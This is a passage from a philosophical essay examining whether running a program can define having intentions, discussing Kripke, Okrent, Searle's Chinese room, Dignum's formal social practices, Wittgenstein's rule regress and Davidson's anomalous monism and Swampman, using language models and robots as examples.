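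We can ask the same question about a calculator, with a threshold too large for it to store. John Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) sets out Kripke's answer from a transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. A real machine has limited storage, so it can't give the right answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers. It also sometimes goes wrong, and it eventually breaks down. We naturally reply that it would give the sum if it had enough storage and nothing went wrong. But Kripke pointed out that to go wrong is to do something other than what one is supposed to do. We can say that the machine is malfunctioning *as an adding machine* or working perfectly *as a quus machine*, and we can't tell from physics which of these it is supposed to be.

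The point about storage seems to me weaker than the point about breakdown. A machine can add two numbers column by column, storing only the carry and applying the same steps to every column. To compute quus with some huge threshold, it would need an extra part to check the size of the numbers, and we could look for that part. So a machine's inner workings can favour plus over quus even for numbers nobody will ever enter.

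A worn gear is a harder case. Suppose that a gear in an adding machine has lost a tooth, and the machine now gives 11 for 7 + 5. By Chalmers's definition, it implements a table that contains this answer. An engineer would say that it is a broken adding machine, but nothing in its physical makeup shows that she is right. Asking the machine wouldn't help, even if it could talk, because we could wonder what it meant by "plus", just as Kripke wondered what he himself meant by it.

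In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), the computer scientist Edward Stabler argues that the standard account of computing can answer Kripke without circular reasoning. His example is a wire that carries voltage pulses. When three pulses go in, three come out, and the laws of physics guarantee the same for any number if nothing interferes. Stabler holds that under these normal conditions, the wire computes the function that returns whatever number it is given.

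Antonio Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, objects that a real wire has a limit. Suppose it carries up to ten pulses, and nothing comes out if more go in. We can call it a limited device for giving numbers back. But people on another planet, who are used to a rule that gives back small numbers and gives 0 for large ones, might call the same wire, with the same physics, an excellent device for following their rule. Ramos-Díaz concludes that no physical fact makes either description the right one. He further argues that because people do follow definite rules, they must have abilities that go beyond matter.

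That further conclusion requires much more than a wire. I think Stabler and his critic are each partly right about the program description. We can state the normal conditions in physical terms, for example that the wire is unbroken and below a certain temperature, without mentioning what the wire is supposed to do. It is then a physical fact that the wire would return up to ten pulses under those conditions. Burgess grants something similar when he says that "malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of program T" arguably does express a physical property. But physics doesn't determine which program we should consider. So even if it is a plain fact that a machine implements a certain table under certain conditions, it isn't a plain physical fact that it *ought* to.

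### Whose purposes?

Raymond Turner's *Computational Intention* (2020) distinguishes between using a definition as a specification and using it as a theory. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides them both. This definition is purely mathematical and doesn't mention any machine. If a programmer uses it as a specification and her program gives 5 for 12 and 18, she will correct the program. Now suppose someone finds the program on a scrap of paper, tries it on several pairs of numbers, and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. He is using the definition as a theory of what the program does, so if the program gives 5 for 12 and 18, he has to correct his theory.

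We can read the program description as a theory or as a specification. As a theory, it describes how the machine changes state and would change state. Nobody needs to have intended any of this, so even a calculator that fell from the sky could satisfy the description. As a specification, it specifies what the machine should do, which depends on the purposes of whoever designed the machine or now uses it. We treat our computers in both ways, usually without noticing, because they mostly do what their makers meant them to do.

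Some philosophers think that even the theory depends on people. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that somebody has to choose which physical differences count as different states, where the machine ends, and how to map its states to symbols. They use this mainly to deny that computation could produce consciousness. The choices are real, as the AND gate shows. But someone also has to choose where a city ends before we can count its residents, and once the boundary is set, the number of residents isn't a matter of choice.

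Even if Kripke is right that a machine runs a definite program only because people intend it to, the machine would not thereby be taking part in a social practice. The old adding machine's answer for 7 + 5 is wrong because we have a practice of adding in which 7 and 5 make 12. We made the machine for use in that practice, and we will mend it or throw it away. A hammer likewise gets its correct use from carpenters, but it isn't a carpenter and doesn't drive nails because one should. In the same way, an adding machine can depend on our practice for its program without doing anything for the reason that our practice requires it.

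Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, discusses a case of Wittgenstein's that makes the gap clearer. A calculating machine comes into existence by accident, an animal walks across its keys, and the machine produces the product of 25 and 20. Wittgenstein doubted that this was calculating, because mathematics needs signs that people also use outside mathematics, for instance to count things. If a community found the machine and started using it for accounts, its answers would become correct or incorrect by that community's standards. But nothing inside the machine would have changed, and it would be no more an accountant than before.

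Human beings didn't design the human brain, so if a program needs a designer or a user, it is hard to see how a brain could have a program. But if we take the program description as a theory, it could be true of a brain too. This reading also suits Okrent better, because he left open that people might satisfy both descriptions.

### A language model's program

A present-day language model is a good test of this, since people often describe it as following rules such as "answer the question" or "be polite". An old-fashioned conversation program might actually contain such a rule. Its author could write that if a message includes the word "mother", the program should reply with a question about the user's family. The rule would still be formal, because the program would only compare strings of letters, but someone who read the program would see a rule about conversation.

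A language model's program contains almost nothing like that to read. The program cuts the text into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through some simple functions. It repeats this through many layers until it has a score for every token in its vocabulary. Then it picks one token, usually by a random choice that favours high scores, adds it to the text, and starts again. Programmers wrote the instructions for this arithmetic, but they didn't choose the weights, which may number many billions. A training process set the weights through many small changes that improved the model's predictions of text and later its replies.

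The table that specifies how the system changes state has to include the weights, because two models can share the same instructions and have completely different outputs when their weights differ. Turing's machine kept its instructions and its other numbers in the same store, and nothing important depends on whether we call the weights part of the program or data that the program uses.

These rules are formal in the sense Okrent needs. Suppose an engineer swaps the code numbers for "red" and "green" and also swaps the weights that belong to them. Every calculation then comes out as before, and the model still writes "red" wherever it would have before. The arithmetic doesn't depend on which token has which number, and none of its steps is defined in terms of a colour, a traffic light or a polite reply. So a language model's program contains neither Dreyfus's rules about the lights and the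 road nor equations for a nervous system.

A language model shows how the three relations differ. A model that answers politely fits the rule "be polite", as a planet fits an equation. Its program is the arithmetic it performs, and "be polite" isn't a line in that program. But a company may also put the sentence "Be polite" at the start of every conversation. The program treats the sentence as more tokens and does the same arithmetic on it as on any other text. If deleting the sentence makes the replies ruder, then the sentence was helping to produce the polite ones. In that case the model was guided, in the causal sense, by a rule about conversation, although its program contained no such rule and didn't change when the sentence was deleted.

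## Why a program might not define what an intention is

Okrent's negative argument is against the proposal that having intentions (in his broad sense) just *is* running the right program. It depends on his view that a program never fully settles what its output ought to be. For example, a language model's arithmetic settles how likely each token is to come next, but not whether the reply ought to have been more polite. The proposal has some appeal because programmed machines have done well at narrow tasks that seem to require rationality. If someone could program a machine to be rational in general, it would be natural to think that we could learn from the program what the machine's rationality, and perhaps its thinking, consists in.

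Okrent's argument has three premises:

1. Nothing has intentions unless, in general, it does what it should because it should.
2. A program specifies what a system will do.
3. No specification of what a system will do settles what it should do.

He concluded that no program specifies what it is to have intentions.

Okrent never showed his conditions to be sufficient, but the first premise only has to state a necessary condition. If a system could run a certain program and still not do what it should, it could run that program without having intentions, so the program doesn't define what it is to have them.

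An example supports the third premise. A driverless car stops at red and goes at green. One night, while it is in the garage, the government reverses the meanings of the two lights. The next morning the car runs the same program and responds to each light as it did the day before, but it is now wrong at every junction. What the car should do has changed while its program has stayed the same, so the program can't have determined what the car should do.

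Okrent also argued from Turing's concession that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every circumstance. This separate argument is weaker than the one from "will" and "should". It doesn't apply to chess, because the rules of chess are complete and fit on a few pages. The argument from "will" and "should" still applies there, since a table of the moves a machine will make doesn't show which moves are legal. Even for traffic, the argument from Turing's concession depends on the assumption that a program for having a mind would have to list what one should do, and a language model's program contains no such list.

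### Ends and results

A lion has no social norms, so anyone who thinks lions have intentions will reject the first premise as it stands. Okrent gave a supporting argument that also applies to lions, because it is only about ends. A system can fail to achieve its end or bring about something else by accident, so we can't tell what it was trying to do from a record of its inputs and outputs.

Even someone who gets what he wanted may not have brought it about intentionally. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) adapts a case from Davidson. Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. A hijacker diverts it to England without Smith noticing. Smith's aim helped to cause the result, but he reached it by luck.

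This argument works well against anyone who defines an end by a record of inputs and outputs. But whether a system implements a program also depends on what it would have done with other inputs. In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (1994) used this to argue that programmed machines can act for ends. His robot flips a switch to turn on a light and, like Davidson's man, alerts a prowler. Hauser held that turning on the light is the robot's aim and alerting the prowler only a side effect, because the robot's program is for turning on the light. He also gave the example of his own computer, which sends signals to a printer to its east, so that initialising the printer and sending electricity east are the same event. If he moved the printer to the other side of the desk, the computer would still initialise it, but the electricity would go west.

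So Okrent's supporting argument is weaker against programs than against records. But Hauser's test doesn't quite support describing the computer as "initialising the printer". If someone plugs an old modem into the printer's socket, the computer will send the modem the same signals, whereas a person who wanted to print would notice the modem and look for the printer cable. The computer's behaviour in such circumstances fits "sending these signals to this socket" better, and we prefer the printer description because we know what the programmer wanted.

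A more elaborate program could do that too. A functionalist, who thinks a state is a desire because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of, may say that having an end is just having enough flexibility of this kind. Okrent's later account of the lion also relies on flexibility. To resist the functionalist, he has to explain why the lion *should* crouch, not just why she will crouch in the many circumstances where crouching leads to food. Until he does, the argument from ends doesn't show that no program could define having a goal. The car in the garage is a better case for him, because the standard there clearly comes from outside the machine.

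### The Chinese room

The best-known argument of this form is in Searle's 1980 paper. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* attacked "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Searle had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. He knew no Chinese, and he imagined sitting in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People pass characters in, he looks up their shapes in the book, and he passes other characters out. The people outside regard these as questions and answers, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if the rule book were its program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. So, he argued, running the program can't be enough for the computer to understand Chinese either.

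*Searle*, a summary from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, sets out the formal argument that Searle later built on the example. Its premises are that programs are formal, that minds have contents, and that form by itself neither constitutes content nor is sufficient for it. The conclusion is that programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them. The summary treats the third premise as a logical truth because one formal system can have infinitely many interpretations.

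Okrent pointed out that his argument is similar in structure to Searle's. In both, a program supplies only form, a mind needs states that are about things, and form isn't enough for that. They differ over what is missing. On Okrent's reading, Searle thinks that meaning requires consciousness and that form isn't enough for consciousness. In the 1980 paper, Searle writes mostly of the causal powers of brains, but consciousness is central to his later work. Searle (2014), in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, holds that consciousness creates observer-relative phenomena and is not itself observer-relative. Okrent's Heidegger thinks that meaning requires acting for ends, not consciousness, and that form isn't enough for acting for ends.

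The man in the Chinese room illustrates the difference. He is conscious, acts for ends and follows some social norms, since he presumably obeys the rule book because he agreed to. But he doesn't write the characters to answer anyone, or because that is how one answers in Chinese. If someone passes in a note asking in Chinese whether he knows the building is on fire, he may pass out the characters for "Yes, I'm leaving now" and stay in his chair. We can therefore explain why he doesn't understand Chinese without appealing to what his experience is like.

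The two accounts also differ over whether giving the computer a body would help. Some of Searle's critics proposed putting it inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle replied that the man would then have more symbols to deal with, some of them from the camera, and would understand no more than before. Okrent can't dismiss the proposal so quickly, because a robot that left the burning building and warned the neighbours in Chinese would at least be doing some of what the man failed to do.

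A third argument has the same form but a stronger conclusion. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act, because forming an intention requires a first-person perspective and no amount of third-person information adds up to one. Berkich reconstructs her argument with the premise that anything operating just by rules on discrete inputs *necessarily* lacks self-consciousness. Neither "form isn't enough for meaning" nor "'will' doesn't settle 'should'" supplies this premise, and Okrent's argument contains nothing like it. With it, Baker moves from a claim about what programs define to a claim about every machine. Berkich also doubts that forming an intention takes self-consciousness, since a caveman escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree."

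### A standard that the machine can violate

Okrent's second premise is too simple, because a program may contain a "should" after all. A faulty chip can fail to carry out a programmer's instructions, and a program can violate its specification, which Turner describes as having "normative governance" over it. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* makes a similar claim about technical artefacts in general. We make them to attain goals, and since we can fail to attain a goal, the idea of such an artefact includes a difference between working properly and malfunctioning.

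If a program does define what an intention is, the "should" comes from the people who use the program as a standard. Turner describes how a theory becomes a specification in ordinary software work. Developers interview their clients and form a theory of what the clients need. Once the theory is stable and everyone agrees on it, they adopt it as the specification. From then on, any mismatch is a fault in the software, even if the document's wording has not changed. Turner, borrowing Wittgenstein's phrase, says the theory has been "hardened into a rule".

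So the second premise should say only that a program specifies a pattern of changes. This helps Okrent's argument, because if the same text can serve as a prediction or as a standard, nothing in the text distinguishes what the machine will do from what it should do. Even when the program serves as a standard, it applies to the machine only as a tool, whereas the first premise is about agents that do things because they should.

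The philosopher John Preston goes further in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, arguing that a device is a digital computer only because somebody has assigned labels to its internal states. The device literally computes, but not intrinsically. If he is right, defining intentions by programs is circular, because people assign those labels intentionally. A functionalist can avoid the circle by agreeing with Chalmers that there is an objective fact about whether a system implements a particular automaton, but that reply doesn't help with the reversed traffic lights.

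### Social practices in logic

Computer scientists have tried to write down social practices in formal notation, which may seem to directly challenge the third premise. *Interactions as Social Practices* (Dignum, 2018) offers such a notation for robots and software agents that deal with people. Its main example is a description of a lecture. The lecture's context includes the roles of lecturer and student, the people in the room, the seats and projector, and where everything is. The lecture's meaning includes its purpose, the values it promotes, and rules about what counts as what, in the way that filling out a ballot in a polling place counts as voting. The description also covers the usual order of events, the norms, how the practice starts and ends, and the abilities that participants need.

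The notation distinguishes what people are expected to do from what they must do. "Students sit down when the lecturer begins" has an actor, an action and a condition, and Dignum calls a statement of this form a strategy. Adding "must" makes it a norm, and adding a penalty as well makes it a rule.

He defines the purpose of an action as follows, leaving out some subscripts:

purpose(a, α, c) = φ ≡ CB[(Salient(a, α, c) ∧ DO(a, α)) → (Goal(a, φ) ∧ Bₐ([α(a)]φ))]

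Here a is an agent, α an action, c a context and φ a result. CB stands for common belief, which means that everyone in the context believes something, believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The purpose of α is φ if it is common belief that whenever a does α and c is the most relevant context, a has φ as a goal and believes that α will bring it about. For instance, the purpose of raising a hand at an auction is to bid, because everyone there believes that a person who raises a hand wants to bid and thinks this is how to do it.

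The definition explains purposes in terms of goals and beliefs. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants a robot to predict what people will do, but Okrent's question is about goals and beliefs themselves. Dignum also assumes that practices are "given and fixed", and doesn't try to explain how they arise or how people maintain them. The longer version, Dignum (2022), in *Social Practices*, keeps this assumption because there is very little formal theory of how practices emerge, though it sketches some ways to make the framework more dynamic. It also says that participants are free to violate a practice, so the framework leaves room for mistakes.

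An agent that used this notation would represent norms, but representing a norm is different from being subject to it. A historian can know every rule of a Roman dinner party without being bound by any of them, and a driver who hasn't heard that a street is now one-way is still bound by that rule. Similarly, a robot may store the norm that students must sit down, but whether it is wrong for the robot to stand depends on whether it is a student at this lecture, and its program can't make it one.

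The stored norm might still matter to the last part of the first premise. If the robot is a student and sits down because of its stored norm, the norm guides it in the causal sense. So Dignum's notation might help someone build a machine that satisfies the practice description, even though the notation doesn't define what counts as satisfying it.

### Rules for applying rules

A programmer who tried to write the rest of the practice into the program would face the same regress as a community that tried to set every standard by stating a rule. Wittgenstein compared a rule to a signpost and asked what determines whether we should go in the direction the finger points or in the opposite one. A second sign could explain the first, but someone could misread that sign too.

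The norm about sitting down has the same problem. It may be unclear whether the lecture has begun when the lecturer taps the microphone. We can add a rule that tapping it counts as beginning, but if the lecturer's sleeve brushes against it, we need another rule for what counts as tapping. If an application were correct only because a further rule made it correct, no application would ever be correct.

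A machine doesn't get stuck in this way. Its program turns the sound from the microphone into numbers and compares them with a threshold, and the circuits that make the comparison don't have to interpret an instruction first. This doesn't solve Wittgenstein's problem, because the threshold only determines what the machine will *treat* as the beginning of the lecture. If the robot also sits down whenever somebody drops a book, people won't conclude that dropping a book begins a lecture.

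For people, too, the regress ends without another rule. Wittgenstein answered that we have learnt to react to signposts in a particular way, and that a person can follow a signpost only where there is a custom of using them. At some point a person simply turns left, much as the circuit switches. The custom makes her turn correct, and we wouldn't find it by examining her alone. So the regress supports Okrent's claim that a program by itself can't define correct conduct, but it doesn't show that people contain something that machines lack, because a complete description of one person's brain wouldn't define correct conduct either.

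### Adding a history and a community

If the definition lacks a custom, a functionalist can try adding one. Beth Preston's work on tools suggests how. In *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998), she argued that we need two notions of function, system function and proper function. Roughly, a thing's system function is what it contributes to some larger arrangement now, and its proper function is what it is supposed to do, usually because of its history. A hammer holding down a pile of papers has the system function of a paperweight and the proper function of a hammer. In *Cognition and Tool Use*, also from 1998, she argued that Heidegger's notion of equipment leads to the view that cognition isn't simply a matter of what goes on in individuals.

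The new definition might be that a system has intentions if it runs a suitable program, acquired its habits through correction by members of a community, and corrects others in the same way. Okrent's argument doesn't rule this out, but it is no longer a definition by program. Imagine two hospital robots with the same program. One has worked on the wards for ten years, where nurses have corrected it and it has corrected new porters. The other left the factory this morning with a copy of the first robot's memory. Both fit the same program description, but only the first meets the new definition. Some people will find it hard to believe that the copy has no intentions, which gives them a reason to reject the new definition, but then they can't use it to rescue the original proposal.

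The functionalist could instead write one program for the whole hospital, including the nurses, the porters and all ten years. The history and the corrections would then be state changes in a larger system. But the hospital would run this program, whereas the original proposal was that an *agent* has a mind by running the right program. The larger program would also specify only how the nurses will respond to the robot. If correct conduct were whatever their responses produce, the whole hospital could never be wrong about it, which is the difficulty Okrent found in one way of reading Brandom.

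A functionalist may answer that the third premise is false if it covers everything that has ever happened. On theories of biological function like Millikan's, what a heart should do depends on how earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce. If such a theory also works for social norms, facts about what has happened do settle what should happen. Okrent's conclusion is compatible with this, because it requires only that a system's own program doesn't settle what the system should do. That can be true even if the program, the history and the community settle it together. Someone who defines intentions by all three can still be a functionalist, but has given up the claim that the mind is a program.

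## What "logically independent" means and what follows from it

Okrent based the positive half of his argument on the claim that the practice description and the program description are "logically independent of one another". Whether this claim implies that one agent "might satisfy both descriptions" depends on what "independent" means.

### Two kinds of independence

Two descriptions are weakly independent if neither entails the other. Write A for "satisfies the practice description", B for "satisfies the program description", and ◇ for "it is logically possible that". The two descriptions are weakly independent if

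◇(A and not B) and ◇(B and not A).

They are fully independent if, in addition,

◇(A and B) and ◇(neither A nor B).

Weak independence doesn't include the claim that one agent could satisfy both descriptions, ◇(A and B). The table gives a possible example of each combination.

| | Runs a program | Doesn't run a program |
|---|---|---|
| Does what it should in a practice, because it should | A robot that nurses have trained to work on their ward (disputed) | A human nurse (disputed) |
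| Doesn't | A pocket calculator (largely undisputed) | A river (disputed) |

The nurse is a disputed case because her brain may run a program too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point about chess in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*. Nobody, not even Garry Kasparov, knows how Kasparov's brain finds good moves, so there is no evidence yet that it works very differently from Deep Blue, the computer that beat him. But full independence requires only possible cases, and we can describe without contradiction a nurse whose brain works in a way that no formal rules capture. Dreyfus thought that real people are like that. The river is disputed only because some philosophers hold that any object runs any program, which would leave the right-hand column empty.

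Weak independence doesn't settle whether such a robot is possible. "Made wholly of copper" and "made wholly of tin" are weakly independent, because neither entails the other, yet nothing can satisfy both. If the practice description and the program description were related in this way, Okrent's premise would be true and his conclusion false.

Full independence makes the descriptions compatible, but only because ◇(A and B) is part of its definition. Someone who argues from full independence therefore has to show first that one agent could satisfy both descriptions, which is already the conclusion of the argument.

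### What Okrent's reasons establish

According to Okrent, a program determines what a system will do but not what it should do, so a system such as a calculator can satisfy the program description without satisfying the practice description. Okrent also accepted Dreyfus's reply to Turing that human behaviour may obey causal laws that no computer program could embody, so an agent might take part in a practice without running a program. Together these points establish weak independence.

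For the robot's cell, Okrent argued by elimination. He could think of only two ways Heidegger's views might rule out a computer with intentions. The first is to show that intentions require consciousness and that a machine following formal rules can't be conscious, but Heidegger argued for neither claim. The second is to start from the premise that no formal rules express what an agent should do. Okrent thought this premise implies only that behaving like a person doesn't guarantee having a person's intentions. He admitted that a computer with a place in a social practice may seem unlikely, and said that a follower of Heidegger isn't entitled to claim more than that.

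This is a good answer to someone who says Heidegger has shown that a computer can't think. It doesn't show that a thinking computer is possible, because failing to find an obstacle doesn't prove there isn't one. The word "might" makes this easy to miss. Okrent's reasons support "might" in the sense of "for all we know". In that sense, someone who hasn't factored 1,001 can truly say that it might be prime, even though it is 7 × 11 × 13 and so could never have been prime.

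We can try to give him a better argument. Nothing can be made wholly of copper and wholly of tin, because these are competing answers to the question of what it is made of. But a coin can be made wholly of copper and used as money, because these descriptions answer different questions. The program description specifies how a system's states change, while the practice description specifies what the system is trying to do and what standards it is subject to. These also seem to answer different questions, which is some reason to expect that one agent could satisfy both descriptions.

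Two descriptions can be about different things and still conflict. "Painted in 1660" is about when a picture was made, and "contains a pigment that nobody produced before 1800" is about its chemistry, but no picture fits both, because a painter can't use a pigment before it exists. A philosopher who thinks that a mechanism can never act for a reason is claiming that "is a mechanism" and "acts for a reason" conflict in a similar way.

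### Possible in what sense?

Logical possibility is also a very low standard, because many things that could never happen are still logically possible. Wallis (2012), in *Philosophy's Movement Toward Cognitive Science*, gives the example of someone who hears that the points of a circle are all equally far from its centre and objects, "But what if the circle is a square?" We can dismiss this objection because what it describes is logically impossible.

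The descriptions "is water" and "contains no hydrogen" don't contradict each other in meaning, since someone in 1700 could believe that water was an element without contradicting herself. But water is H₂O, and on a view that Kripke and Putnam made popular in the 1970s, being H₂O is what it is to be water. A liquid without hydrogen could not have been water, even if it filled the lakes and quenched thirst. On this view, nothing could satisfy both descriptions, although their meanings allow it. The same might be true of intentions. If nothing can have purposes unless it is alive, and nothing alive runs a program, then no agent could satisfy both of Okrent's descriptions, although neither of them mentions life.

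The laws of nature and the amount of matter in the universe set further limits. A program that lists a suitable reply for every possible hour of conversation involves no contradiction, but the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineering is more restrictive, since a machine can obey the laws of physics and yet be too expensive or complicated for anyone to build.

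Building a machine shows that it is possible in all of these senses, but the absence of a contradiction doesn't show that an engineer could build it. Okrent seems to have seen this, since he didn't think his argument removed the need to try building one.

### Why there may be no laws linking mind and body

To show that the practice description excludes less than it seems to, Okrent borrowed an argument from Davidson. Davidson, in *Mental Events*, first published in 1970, started with three claims that seem to conflict:

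1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones. If someone sank the battleship Bismarck, his decisions helped to cause its sinking.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
3. No strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events.

A strict law has no exceptions. If the decision caused the sinking and a strict law covers the two events, it seems there must be a strict law about decisions, which the third claim denies.

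Davidson's solution was that one event causes another however we describe them, but laws apply to events only under certain descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* illustrates the difference with a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event caused the bridge to collapse. But no law relates newsworthy events to collapsing bridges, so to find a law that applies, we would have to describe the explosion in physical terms. In the same way, the decision that helped to sink the Bismarck falls under a strict law only if it also has a physical description. Davidson concluded that the decision *is* a physical event. He called his view anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event that has a physical cause or effect is itself physical, and it is anomalous because no strict law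 covers such an event when we describe it as mental.

All of this depends on the claim that no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. Davidson began his case for it by considering attempts to define beliefs in terms of behaviour. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he makes the sound "Yes" when someone makes the sound "Is there life on Mars?" We then have to add that he understands English, that he meant his "Yes" as an answer, that he noticed the question, and so on, and each added condition uses another mental term.

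He explained the pattern by comparing beliefs with lengths. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we would suspect our measurements or decide that the rods weren't rigid, because without the rule we couldn't assign lengths at all. Ascribing beliefs depends on a different rule. We have to find the person largely consistent and his actions largely reasonable given what he wants, or we can't say what he believes. We must also be ready to revise what we said about one belief when we learn about others. Describing something physically doesn't require us to find anyone reasonable. So a generalisation that links mental and physical descriptions can be useful and roughly true, like most practical wisdom about people, but we can't sharpen it into a strict law without changing to a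 purely physical vocabulary.

This is a persuasive account of how we interpret people, but Davidson admitted that nothing he could say about it "deserves to be called a proof". A critic may reply that even if we collect evidence about two things in different ways, a law may still connect them. We use quite different methods to measure heat and to count moving molecules, yet laws connect heat with molecular motion.

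### What Okrent took from Davidson

Okrent used the argument against an inference that a defender of thinking machines might make. If the laws that govern a person's behaviour could be programmed, a machine running the program would make all the movements that the person makes in the same physical situations. The defender might then infer that the machine has intentions because the person does.

Okrent thought not. He replaced Davidson's standard of rationality with social norms. The standard for whether two movements are physically the same differs from the standard for whether they are the same action in a social practice. If no law connects the two standards, we can't infer that a machine intends what a person intends from the fact that it moves as she does. He added that changing the society around an agent might change whether it had intentions, even if its movements stayed the same.

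If Davidson is right, no strict laws lead from the state of a person's brain to what she intends, yet she still has intentions. So the lack of such laws can't show that a machine has no intentions.

Davidson's claim that there are no strict laws linking formal and mental descriptions doesn't help show that the robot can think. If the claim covers the generalisation "Nothing that runs a program has intentions", then that generalisation is not a strict law. But the same reasoning would rule out a strict law that no single hydrogen atom has intentions, and it is hard to imagine an exception to that. So either Davidson's claim doesn't cover generalisations about what lacks a mind, or it is false.

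Davidson's argument that mental events are physical doesn't carry over to programs either. It depends on his assumption that physics has strict laws covering every physical event. A line in a program isn't a strict law, because the chip running it can overheat, and many events aren't steps in any program. So if all of Davidson's claims are true, anyone who acts for reasons is also a physical object, and we have a good model of how one event can have two descriptions that no law connects. This leaves open whether one of those descriptions could be a program.

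### Depending without being deducible

Davidson held that a person's thoughts depend on the physical even if no laws connect mind and body. In his terms, the mental *supervenes* on the physical, which means that two events can't be alike in every physical respect and differ in a mental one.

One thing can depend on another in this way even if we can't deduce it from the other. Davidson's model was truth in a formal language, specifically a consistent one that can express a certain amount of arithmetic and describe its own sentences by their spelling. Once we have fixed what the symbols mean, whether a sentence is true depends on its spelling, in that two sentences with the same spelling can't differ in truth. We can also pick out any particular true sentence by spelling it. But the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no description in that language, however long, fits all of its true sentences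 and no others.

Davidson warned against pressing the comparison, because Tarski had a proof and he didn't. He also allowed that some long physical description might happen to fit exactly the events that are, for example, decisions, but he claimed that we would have no reason to treat the match as a law. So even someone who knew the world's whole physical history might be unable to predict or explain a single decision, described as a decision.

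Supervenience is consistent with Okrent's remark about changing an agent's society. Even if the mental can't differ without a physical difference, two agents can move identically and have different intentions, because the physical difference can lie outside their bodies. Davidson made this point in *The Material Mind* (1973). The same gesture may mean "yes" in Austria and "no" in Greece, but Austria and Greece are physically different places, so two such gestures are never alike in *all* physical respects.

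Supervenience doesn't by itself favour Davidson over philosophers who think the mind reduces to something physical. In *Reduction of Mind*, David Lewis also held that the whole truth about the world, including the mental part, supervenes on a pattern of fundamental properties and relations. Some critics doubt that Davidson can keep the combination at all. In *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism*, Hemmo and Shenker ask whether our descriptions of events capture kinds that already exist or create them. They argue that Davidson must either identify kinds of mental event with more basic kinds, which he wanted to avoid, or accept a form of dualism. They also think that a thoroughly reductive theory could give the mental as much freedom from law as Davidson gave it.

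If they are right, anomalous monism faces a serious problem, but Okrent's point about behaviour mostly still holds. He needs only the claim that an agent's movements don't determine its intentions. Someone who believes that every mental state is identical with a kind of physical state can accept this claim, as long as the physical state includes more than movements.

### An artificial man and a man from a swamp

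Two of Davidson's thought experiments test how much we can learn from physical knowledge. In *The Material Mind*, he imagined an artificial man called Art and supposed that we knew everything about how his body and brain work. We could then discover exactly which sights, sounds and smells would lead Art to say "That's a whale" when someone asks what he sees. The experiment tests whether we would also know what he means by "whale".

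Davidson thought that we would know no more than we do about a human speaker. We would have to ask what Art would say if he learnt that the thing in the water wasn't a mammal, and his answer would help only if we knew what he meant by "mammal". If the whale looked tiny, it would matter whether Art believed he was looking through the wrong end of a telescope. Each answer depends on others, so we have to interpret everything he says and does together, as we do with each other. The only advantage of knowing the mechanism is that we could find out what Art would say by taking him apart instead of setting up experiments.

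Davidson assumed that we could test Art for the ability to speak as we test a man, by seeing how he behaves in various circumstances. Neither Art's origin nor our complete knowledge of his mechanism counted against him. Presumably we would learn no more about what a machine meant from its full program, and have no more reason to deny that it meant anything. But Davidson didn't say that Art ran a program, so Art isn't an example of an agent that satisfies both descriptions.

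The artificial man in Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) has no maker. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into his exact physical copy. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Yet Davidson claimed that Swampman has no thoughts at all, that he doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that he means nothing by "house", because he never learnt the word.

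Many readers find this hard to accept. Putnam had written that it is "absurd" to think that two people in relevantly similar physical states could differ psychologically. Davidson wasn't sure that he and Putnam disagreed, since it was unclear what Putnam counted as a psychological state. If Davidson is right, Swampman behaves exactly as the real Davidson would but doesn't have the same intentions. And if the real Davidson's brain ran a program, Swampman's runs it too.

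None of this rules out thinking machines. Davidson said in a footnote that he wasn't suggesting that artificial objects, or objects that arose by accident, couldn't think. Swampman only needs time to acquire a history of dealings with people and things. A hospital robot that starts work with a copy of an experienced robot's memory may not even need that time, because its memories come from real wards and nurses through the other robot. Anyone who holds that Swampman thinks from the start must say that an agent's history doesn't matter, which removes one possible objection to the idea that a newly built machine can think.

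Okrent's own claim was about society rather than history, and Davidson's support for it is less reliable. The same essay discusses an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Davidson once believed that arthritis was inflammation of the joints caused only by calcium deposits, so he thought that gout wasn't arthritis. He was wrong, because English speakers use "arthritis" more widely. Burge held that if Davidson had been physically the same but had lived among people who used the word in the narrower way, his belief would have been a different one, and true. This is very close to what Okrent needs, since only the community has changed.

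Davidson rejected it. He agreed that what we think depends partly on things outside us, but he argued that if other people's use of words fixed our thoughts in the way Burge described, we would often be wrong about what we ourselves believe. He thought we generally know what we believe. Okrent could reply that his claim concerns the correct use of hammers and traffic lights, where we are often ignorant of the community's standard. Still, the step from "no strict laws" to "a different society may mean different intentions" is Okrent's own addition to Davidson's argument.

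### The queen that comes out early

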